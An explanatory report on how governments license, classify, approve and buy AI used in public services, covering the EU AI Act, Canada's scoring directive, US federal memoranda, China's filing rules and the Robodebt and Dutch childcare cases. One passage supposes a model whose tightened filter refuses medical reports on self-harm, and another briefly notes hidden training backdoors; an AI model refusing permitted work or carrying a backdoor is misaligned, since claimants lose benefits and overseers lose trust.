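# Licensing and export rules for AI systems used in public services

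## What it means to license AI that a government uses

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, flag possible fraud, screen travellers and draft official decisions. Much of that software comes from abroad or depends on a foreign company's model, so two bodies of law apply to it. The first governs whether a system may be used in public services. Its strictest tool is the licence, a public authority's permission without which nobody may lawfully supply or use the system. A less strict option is a conformity assessment, in which the supplier or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The second body of law governs what may leave a country. Its main tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled good, software or technology to a foreign place or person.

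### What governments use AI for

*Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries that took part used AI in at least one area of government. Of these, 31 used it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. The answers describe 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part, so present use is probably wider.

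The United States publishes an inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies and omits the Pentagon and the intelligence services, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, were deployed or being piloted. Agencies marked 445 as high-impact, meaning that the system's output decides or strongly shapes a person's rights, benefits, liberty or access to services. The EU's legal term is "high-risk". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also gives 445 but counts 41 agencies, and it puts growth since 2024 at 69%, compared with the official 105%.

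Such counts are a poor guide to the stakes, because one entry may be a transcription tool for a dozen staff and another may affect every claimant in the country. The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, has only 17 entries that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its list.

### Systems that advise and systems that decide

Brazil's Alice system scans public purchases for signs of fraud, error and waste. According to the OECD, it checked nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. A system like this advises, because it flags purchases and an auditor still has to find out what happened. A system makes the decision itself if its output takes effect without an official making their own judgement, for example when a low score stops a payment.

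The hard cases lie in between, where software recommends a decision and a person approves it. Under US federal policy, their treatment depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effect. Kupor (2026), writing as director of the government's personnel office, applied that test to recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* and called the inquiry "functional, not formal". Software may find and summarise the parts of an application that bear on the job's requirements. If the official then reads the underlying documents and reaches a conclusion from them, the software has only advised. If officials in practice approve its output without looking at the record, the output is the principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

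It seems right to label an AI system high-risk when its output is the principal basis for a decision. But applying that test requires knowing how officials work in practice, which nobody can determine from the software's design. The test also gives agencies a way to avoid stricter rules. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, more than half of them because the agency judged that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

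### The parties, and an invented example

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 200,000 disability claims a year, or about 800 every working day. It uses software from a local vendor to read each claimant's form and medical reports, summarise the evidence against the legal criteria, and propose whether to award the benefit, refuse it, or ask for more evidence. An official signs every decision. To read the documents, the software uses a language model that the vendor did not train but pays to access. A foreign developer runs the model in a data centre abroad.

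Whether this system advises or decides depends partly on staffing. If an official works 1,600 hours a year, 200,000 claims require 125 officials at an hour per file, or 21 at ten minutes per file. In ten minutes an official can check that a summary is coherent but can hardly read a medical history, so by Kupor's test the system very likely decides if the agency has only 21 officials.

The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The vendor and the foreign developer are both providers, organisations that develop an AI system or supply it under their own name. The vendor is also a "downstream provider" under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, because it builds a model into a system. The term applies whether the model is the provider's own or comes from another company under contract. The same article makes a public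 authority a provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. An agency that commissioned the claims application and used it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

Two states have power over these organisations. The agency's own state makes the rules for its public services and answers to the claimants. The state where the developer is based controls the developer's exports and can give it orders. Claimants can vote and sue in the agency's state but usually can do neither in the developer's.

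### Three separate permissions

The claims application may need permission at three points, from officials who are asking different things.

The agency's state may require permission to supply or use the application domestically. The state is concerned with this particular use and the people it affects, so it checks how often the application misreads medical evidence, whether it does worse for some groups of claimants, and whether a refused claimant can find out why. The check covers the whole arrangement, including the vendor's instructions to the model and the time officials have for each file, because even an excellent model can be part of a bad claims system.

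A state, most likely the developer's own, may require the developer to get permission before releasing the model that an application runs on. Such requirements are usually considered for frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. The concern is what anyone could do with such a model, such as finding software flaws to attack, and not its use in handling disability claims. In the United States this step is voluntary so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the White House in the spring of 2026 explored a government review of models before release. The order issued in June only set up a scheme in which willing companies give the government early access to their models.

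The developer's state may also require an export licence. The official considers what the technology can do, who will receive it and where. A developer may need a licence to share controlled technology with its own foreign engineers, even inside the country, because the law treats its release to a foreign national there as a "deemed export".

Having one of these permissions does not grant any of the others. The application could pass every test that the agency's state sets and still lose its model to a foreign export order that has nothing to do with benefits. Neither the vendor nor the agency's own regulator could do anything about it. States can also easily switch roles. If the vendor sells its application to a benefits agency in a neighbouring state, its home state becomes the exporting state, and the neighbour has to decide whether to let the system in.

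### Three ways of depending on foreign AI

The OECD found governments using commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and also running published models such as Meta's Llama on their own machines. In both cases, the supplier is often a foreign company. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that US firms dominate almost all major layers of software in the EU.

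A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud company, which can switch it off remotely. An open-weight model has public weights, the numbers that make it work, so others can run it on their own computers. The benefits agency uses a third arrangement, a local vendor's application that uses a foreign model. The foreign company, or the state that can give it orders, keeps different powers under each arrangement.

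| What the foreign side can still do | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the state's own computers | Local vendor's application on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Yes, at once | No | Yes, by cutting off the vendor |
| Alter it | Yes, at any time | Not after the download | Yes, and the vendor can too |
| Read the data | Yes, whatever the agency sends | No, if the state also controls the network | Yes, whatever the vendor passes on |
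| Stop updates | Yes | Yes, by not publishing the next version | Yes |

An agency that licenses a hosted model pays for answers from a system that runs abroad. The provider can change its prices, terms of service, permitted uses and access, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building AI search that needs no outside provider. A government can also force a change, as when a US export directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that such an order can come without notice and usually leaves the customer no remedy under the contract.

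An agency will notice if a developer switches off its model, but it may not notice if the developer alters the model. For example, if the developer tightens a safety filter, the model might begin to refuse medical reports that describe self-harm. The benefits agency might see only a rise in claims marked "incomplete", most of them from people with mental illness.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days' retention of their data, so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. That is a respectable reason, and retention does not mean that anybody reads the files. But a benefits agency using the model would be leaving a month of medical histories on a foreign company's systems, where that company's government might be able to reach them.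 Woodward and Rogoyski draw here on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between two powers of a state at the hub of a network, cutting others off from it and watching what passes through it.

An open-weight model removes most of this. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat as a danger because misuse becomes impossible to stop. For a government that fears a cut-off it is the main attraction. What the developer can still do is keep the next version to itself, and the agency's copy then slowly falls behind. The developer has also already shaped the model, and the agency inherits whatever went in. Retraining can correct the faults that testers find, but as *Project Greenhouse* warns, success on those tests does not prove that every unwanted behaviour or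 hidden backdoor has gone. (A backdoor is a trigger, planted during training, that makes the model misbehave on cue.)

A government that runs an open-weight model itself needs hardware and staff. A small language model runs on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Only 13 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey reported that their national governments use the specialised chips that such models need. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), many authorities must in practice choose between running a limited model on conventional servers and sending data to an outside provider. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for sensitive government work and critical services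 costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a lot for one benefits agency, but not for a state that shares the machines among many. A government that rents foreign cloud servers instead is again exposed to a shutdown, this time by the cloud company.

The vendor's application is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because the contract, the invoice and the support desk are all domestic. Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development. Some contractors build on hosted models. For example, Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, has agreed with Anthropic to build products on its Claude models for clients that include the public sector.

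An agency can audit a local vendor and sue it at home. But the agency's contract with the vendor does not bind the developer, and buying through an intermediary does not protect the agency from an export order. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski record, businesses that reached the Anthropic models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the developer. A prudent vendor might keep a second model ready, but after a switch the agency would be running a system it had not tested, and the new model might refuse different people.

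Without a second model, claims pile up at 4,000 a week. The agency with 21 officials would get through about 670 of them if officials spent an hour reading each full file.

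## Deciding which systems need permission

A government department may run hundreds of pieces of software, most of which it can use without anyone's permission. Lawmakers identify the rest in three main ways. The EU lists the uses that need permission. Canada requires its departments to fill in a questionnaire and decides based on the score. Rules for general-purpose models depend on how capable a model is or how much computing was used to train it. Software not covered by any of these methods usually goes into service without an outside check.

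### A list of uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A use in one of these areas counts only if the annex names it. Mir (2024) points out in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* that most of the listed uses affect only or mainly public authorities. These include judging the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, helping to examine asylum applications and deciding which emergency calls come first.

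Point 5(a) of the annex covers AI that a public authority, or a contractor acting for it, uses to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count invalidity benefits among these, so disability claims are covered, but tax remission is not. An AI system used to decide on tax reductions for parents might therefore fall outside the list, while one used to decide on an allowance of the same value would be on it.

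Even a listed use may be exempt. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take its system out of the high-risk class if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgement unless a person properly reviews it
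- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

Some systems are exempt on the grounds that they do not materially influence a decision. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate matters such as a person's health, reliability or economic situation.

The benefits agency's claims application would be high-risk because it proposes whether to award or refuse the benefit, and a recommendation on a specific case is more than preparation. It also evaluates each claimant's health from personal data, which looks like profiling. The draft guidelines exempt software that only summarises medical reports, if the official must review the relevant information in them before deciding. The official's signature does not change the classification, because the European Commission holds that requiring human involvement is not enough to avoid it. The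 vendor also could not avoid it by splitting the product into a summariser and a recommender, since components that jointly influence a decision count as one system.

If the vendor removed the recommendation and sold only neutral summaries, with instructions telling officials to read the underlying reports, it could claim the exemption. This is because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission says the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. But if the agency has only 21 officials, they would in practice decide from the summaries, and a summary that omits a diagnosis can cause someone to lose a benefit. The exemption would assume that the agency has enough staff to read the reports, which the vendor cannot verify and the agency would prefer not to examine.

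Under the final Act, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve that decision in advance. Mir notes that the European Parliament had wanted advance approval. The provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cut two items from that registration, including the short summary of the provider's grounds. An organisation that represents claimants can therefore see in the database which exemption a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons. Regulators can still demand the full assessment.

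An official might paste a medical report into a general-purpose assistant that the agency never bought for handling claims. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published for comment in May 2026 treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider markets the assistant for every purpose and does not consistently exclude those uses. The assistant is then high-risk. If the provider does exclude them and the agency goes ahead anyway, the agency may take on the provider's legal duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the EU's AI Act means.

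### When the EU duties begin

The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved that date to 2 December 2027 in the Omnibus. For AI that forms part of products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were delays with the technical standards and with the national authorities that would apply them.

Providers and deployers of systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin have to comply only if the design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, they must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Commission's draft guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for counting as an existing system, but the Omnibus, which came later, ties the cut-off to the start of the duties. A vendor can keep selling new copies of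 an existing system under the old terms as long as the design stays the same.

If the benefits agency puts its application into service in November 2027 and does not change the design, it has until August 2030 to comply. By then it would have handled about 530,000 claims in the 32 months since the duties began for everyone else. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner, which gives the vendor a reason to keep an outdated model. Mir suspects that the long transition is meant to let authorities recover what they have already spent. He also notes that it is stricter than the rule for private companies, which have no final deadline for existing systems they do not change.

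### A score

Canada's federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, whether or not the software uses AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production, publish the result, and repeat the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

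The assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The table shows the official maximum scores alongside invented scores for the claims application.

| Area of risk | Maximum | Claims application |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
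| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 97 |

A score of 97 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the application at Level III, "high impact". A department gets a 15% deduction from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of 77, and no deduction if it earns fewer. Here, the deduction would lower the score to 82, or 49%, and move the application to Level II.

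That single point matters because the requirements depend on the level. The Government of Canada requires peer review from Level II upwards, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. The law firm Osler lists further duties that can increase with the level, such as staff training and backup plans. According to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, at Level IV the department needs specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

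| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software or a person | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software or a person | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

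So one mitigation point could decide whether the agency may let the software refuse a disability claim without an official's involvement. The same is true of any project with a risk score between 51% and about 59%. It makes sense to give some reward for good safeguards, but safeguards do not make a refusal any less serious for the claimant.

The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, and the Government of Canada tells it to choose the lowest-scoring option if it does not know an answer. This is prudent for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But the same rule can understate risk, because a department that has never studied how its errors affect disabled claimants may get a lower risk score than one that has. Publishing the answers gives some protection, since outsiders can compare them with what they know of the programme.

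### The power of the model

A third approach is based on the model rather than its use. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and bills to license frontier models contain similar thresholds. Developers of models in this class must test them, try to break their safeguards, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Unlike a list of uses, a compute threshold can be applied before anyone knows what people will do with the model.

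The threshold is a poor guide to which public service systems should need permission. The foreign model behind the claims application might well exceed it, but the resulting duties fall on the developer and do not require anyone to check how the application treats claimants. If the vendor switched to a small, cheap model below the threshold, those duties would no longer apply, although a weaker model would probably misread more medical evidence.

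An agency could use fraud-scoring software to choose whom to investigate across an entire country, even though such software needs very little computing. If the agency trains a model on 100,000 old files with 100 facts in each, and goes through them 1,000 times at six operations per fact, the training takes 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. That is less than a hundred-trillionth of the AI Act's threshold, and an ordinary laptop could do it.

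### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which claimants reported at the time. The tax office had annual figures. Software compared the two, and if they differed, the government asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt.

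A hypothetical benefit illustrates the error. It pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when she has no income. She is entitled to the full A$7,800. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would lower each payment by A$425, so the software calculates a debt of A$5,525 even though she owes nothing.

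In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

The AI Act's list would not have covered Robodebt. Annex III includes reclaiming benefits, but the Act applies only to AI systems, which must infer from their input how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the Act's exclusion of software that follows rules defined solely by people. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) adds that even a simple forecast based on a mean falls outside the definition, and Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 is simpler still. A compute threshold would also have missed the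 scheme, because it involved no trained model.

Canada's directive would have covered Robodebt if it had applied in Australia at the time. Questions about the algorithm carry only 15 of the 169 risk points, so software that scored zero on all of them could still reach 91% and Level IV. It is less certain which level Robodebt would have reached, because the department would have supplied the answers. Officials who believed that claimants owed the money might have described the effects as small and easy to reverse.

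A review might not have stopped Robodebt either. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage, but a royal commission found in 2023 that lawyers in Australia's social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The government went ahead anyway. Canada's requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV would have hindered Robodebt most. The Australian government had been carrying out about 20,000 reviews a year, and automation raised that to as many as 20,000 a week. It could not have kept up that pace if an official had needed to establish each person's real income.

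### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare allowances. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand, but the system did not show them what had raised the score. One factor was nationality, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Parents who could not document part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

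The model caused only part of this. In 2014, for instance, the tax administration stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency, without relying on individual risk scores. The harsh repayment rule came from a reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Even a perfect licensing rule for software would not have changed either.

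The EU's list would have covered the model itself. The European Commission gives an almost identical example, in which software flags benefit applications for possible fraud and an official then investigates. That software counts as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A score of this kind also evaluates people's reliability, so the profiling rule removes the exemption. The guidelines on the definition of AI explicitly include fraud detection trained on labelled data. However, they exclude some uses of regression, a standard statistical method, and a provider with a very simple model might try to argue that its system is excluded too.

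This protection depends on how the tax administration built the score. If officials had written a checklist by hand, with extra points for foreign nationality, the software would have followed human-defined rules and fallen outside the Act, though the parents would have been no better off. If a model like the tax administration's were in use in a member state today, its operators would have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly changed its design.

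Under Canada's directive, both the trained model and the checklist would have needed an assessment because both support decisions about people's money. The questionnaire covers how the software uses protected characteristics, and from Level II an outside expert could have noticed the nationality factor. A compute threshold would not have applied to either version.

### How wide to draw the line

Administrative lawyers have criticised the AI Act for this kind of gap. Mir argues that the Act's main duties cover only a very small part of the automated systems that public authorities use. Systems that follow fixed rules fall outside the Act, most AI is not on its high-risk list, and some listed systems are exempt. Smuha confirms that AI outside the Act's regulated categories faces no new requirements.

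The list can also include too much. Under the draft guidelines, AI that picks people to invite for a mammogram is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. Wrongly leaving someone out could do real harm, but an authority can correct that with a general invitation. It is hard to defend a rule that covers this system but not one that sent unlawful debts to 433,000 people.

The European Commission defends the limited list as a way to spare most systems unnecessary burdens. A practical argument for it is that a longer list would fill reviewers' time with trivial cases and leave less for dangerous ones. The US inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. If a review takes 20 working days and a reviewer works 220 days a year, reviewing the high-impact uses within a year would take about 40 reviewers, and reviewing all of them would take about 330. The EU's own delay also supports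 this argument, since the standards and authorities were not ready even for a short list.

But this argument holds only if every system covered gets the same review. If reviewers spent one day screening each of the 3,611 uses and did a full review of only 445, they would need about 57 people, 17 more than for the short list alone. Including software with fixed rules would raise that number, and nobody has a good count of such software. Screening would also miss some dangerous systems. Still, a day would be enough to ask whether a system can reclaim money, how many people it affects and who has to prove an error, and those answers would have identified Robodebt as needing a full review.

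The evidence favours a rule that covers any software that makes or shapes decisions about individuals, whatever technique it uses, with the depth of review depending on the harm and the number of people affected. Canada's rules come closest, but they would be better if they scored unknown risks high and did not let safeguards lower a system's impact level. EU states can adopt parts of this approach on their own. According to Mir, the AI Act prevents them from restricting the development of AI that is not high-risk, but lets them impose further safeguards on their own authorities. For example, a member state could require its benefits agency to register and assess every automated system it uses on claimants, including those that only do simple arithmetic, such as dividing by 26.

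## Choosing between a licence, certification, registration and purchasing rules

Once a government has decided which systems need permission, it must choose what kind to require. The options range from a full licence to a register entry that nobody has to approve. They differ in who decides, what evidence the decision-maker sees, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the authority does not reply.

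US drug law shows why it matters whether a product is approved automatically when the authority misses its deadline. Under the law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, so an overworked FDA would let drugs through unreviewed. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and a new drug now needs the FDA's positive approval, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA is too overworked to review it.

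| Form | Who decides | Main evidence | Who has to prove the case | If the authority does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority | The applicant's file and any tests the authority demands | The applicant | The system stays out of use, unless the law treats silence as approval |
| Outside certification | An approved assessment body | The provider's documents and quality controls | The provider | No certificate, so no sale |
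| Self-assessment | The provider | Its own documents and tests | The provider keeps the proof, but a regulator has to look for faults | The provider may sell |
| Internal approval | An official of the agency that will use the system | The agency's own tests and assessment | The project team | Use may begin, because no outside authority has to reply |
| Registration | Nobody | Facts that the provider or agency enters | Nobody | Use may begin |
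| Purchasing rules | The buying agency | Whatever the contract demands | The bidder | No contract, but the bidder can sell elsewhere |

### Self-assessment in the EU

The EU relies mostly on self-assessment. For seven of the eight areas on its high-risk list, including benefits, policing and border control, Article 43 of the AI Act requires providers to check their own systems without an outside body. The current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", and the procedure resembles the one toy manufacturers follow.

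The vendor of the benefits agency's claims application would go through these steps:

1. It sets up a risk-management system, checks the quality of its data, writes technical documentation and builds in automatic logs.
2. It writes instructions for the agency and designs the application so that officials can oversee it.
3. It tests the application's accuracy, robustness and security.
4. It compares its documents, quality controls and development process with the Act's requirements.
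5. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that many EU products carry, and enters the application in the EU database.

The vendor can then sell the application without waiting for approval. A regulator can later ask for the documents and fine the vendor if they are inadequate, but it first has to pick this vendor out of all the others.

The vendor did not train the language model, so it also depends on the foreign developer for much of what it needs to know. The European Union's Digital Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. A small vendor may not get good terms from a large developer.

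Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside check. The provider can still assess its own system if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that give a presumption of compliance. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Because the standards are delayed, face recognition must go to an outside assessor, while the vendor of a benefits system can decide for itself what level of accuracy is sufficient.

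A notified body must be independent of the provider, keep qualified staff and do no consultancy work. However, the provider can usually choose which notified body to use, which gives these bodies a reason to be lenient. A new notified body may start work if neither the European Commission nor another member state objects within two weeks, or within two months if the body has no accreditation certificate.

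The Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, after considering whether there are enough assessors. That would be the easiest way to require independent checks of benefits systems.

### Impact assessment and registration

The benefits agency has a duty of its own. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. The assessment has six parts. An honest one for the claims application might look like this:

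| What the agency must describe | The agency's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The application summarises each file and proposes a decision, and an official signs |
| How long and how often | Every working day, for about 800 claims |
| Who is likely to be affected | Disabled claimants, including people with mental illness and people who write poorly |
| Specific risks of harm | A summary leaves out a diagnosis and the agency refuses a valid claim |
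| Human oversight | 21 officials, with ten minutes per file |
| What happens if things go wrong | A complaints desk, and a return to reading files by hand |

The fifth answer in the agency's assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act should worry readers, but the agency only has to notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the agency must stop. In similar cases, the agency may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor, even though the vendor does not know how many officials the agency employs.

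The Omnibus makes the assessment easier. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, will supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. Agencies can also avoid copying by referring to relevant parts of any data protection assessment they have already done. But the easier process may produce assessments that nobody has thought about, especially if an agency lets software fill in the answers.

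Article 49 requires a provider to register a high-risk system before selling it, and a public authority to register its use of the system before starting. The authority's entry includes a summary of its impact assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, although the people affected are often the least able to find out what software a government has used on them. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

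According to Cooley, another law firm, the European Commission proposed ending the registration requirement for providers who consider their listed system exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament and member states kept the requirement but agreed to a shorter form. They were right to keep it, because regulators need to know which systems providers treat as exempt to check whether the exemptions are justified.

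### Internal approval and purchasing rules in the United States

US federal agencies approve their own systems under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to every high-impact use or stop using the system. An agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions like those of real use
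- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm after launch
- train the staff who operate the system
- make sure that people can oversee it and intervene
- offer those affected a human review or appeal where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment goes further than the EU's because someone in the agency who did not work on the project must review it, and a named official must accept the risk. But the reviewer is still a colleague of the people who want the system, and the official may be under pressure to cut a backlog.

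The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB but does not need its consent. If the claims application ran in a US agency where 4,000 claims piled up every week, an officer could plausibly argue that months of testing would impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers, which at least lets outsiders object. Small pilots can also be exempt.

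A second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It tells agencies to seek contracts that let them take their data and move to another supplier, and to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also encourages agencies to buy American AI and asks for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Such a notice clause would help with unannounced changes to hosted models.

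In December 2025, OMB added to these terms with Memorandum M-26-04, which requires contracts for large language models to include principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The memorandum followed an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". A government can change its demands on suppliers quickly this way, since OMB needed no vote in Congress and a later administration could reverse the terms just as easily.

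Purchasing rules are especially useful to a state that depends on foreign AI, because its regulator may struggle to fine a developer abroad, but the developer will often accept conditions to win a contract. The US government has much more bargaining power than a small country's benefits agency, which may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so a claimant who loses a benefit usually cannot rely on the contract's conditions.

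### Filing in China

China comes closer to licensing, though officially it requires only a "filing". Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's provincial office examines the filing first, then the national office reviews it. In practice, companies wait for a filing number before launching the service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. If an app only calls a model already on file, the company can usually register it with the local office through a simpler process.

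The company supplies the evidence. Under a 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national one, it should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The applicant has to meet the authority's measurable criteria, which is more than the EU demands of a benefits vendor. But many of the criteria concern political content, so a model could pass and still be poor at reading medical reports.

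The measures cover services for the public, so they would probably not apply to a claims application that only officials use. In October 2025, the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued guidance on large models in government that covers such uses. Under the guidance, models are an aid to officials, staff may not enter state secrets into models that are not cleared to handle them, and counties should in most cases share computing and models with higher levels of government. The guidance does not create a separate licence for each use.

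### Proposals for a true licence

The US lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for licensing in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how complex and dangerous they are. It would set standards for some, require disclosure for others, and require its approval before anyone could sell the most dangerous. Tutt used drugs as the model because harm from a drug or an algorithm can be hard to trace to its cause, so lawsuits after the event do not work well. But a drug does much the same thing in every hospital, while the claims application might be safe with 125 officials and unsafe with 21.

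*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes a more detailed scheme. A high-risk system would be unlawful by default, and its provider would have to show a public authority that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish this kind of justification from an explanation of how the system works. Robodebt could be explained by saying that the software spread annual income evenly over the year, but justifying it would have required showing that this was a lawful way to calculate a debt, which nobody could have done.

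The licence would cover a purpose as well as a product. A state might permit face recognition for finding terrorists but refuse it for catching speeding drivers or detecting benefit fraud. The authority would publish the provider's justification, or a summary of it, to help people contest decisions. Applicants would pay fees, and licences could require audits and renewal. The scheme could start with the largest companies and the most troubling uses, and might treat systems already in service as licensed.

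Malgieri and Pasquale call the draft AI Act a "timid" version of the same idea. It is weaker than that suggests, because a vendor of benefits systems assesses itself. The final Act added the impact assessment and the public summary of it, so part of their criticism is out of date. The rest still applies, because no authority has to find the system acceptable before the agency uses it.

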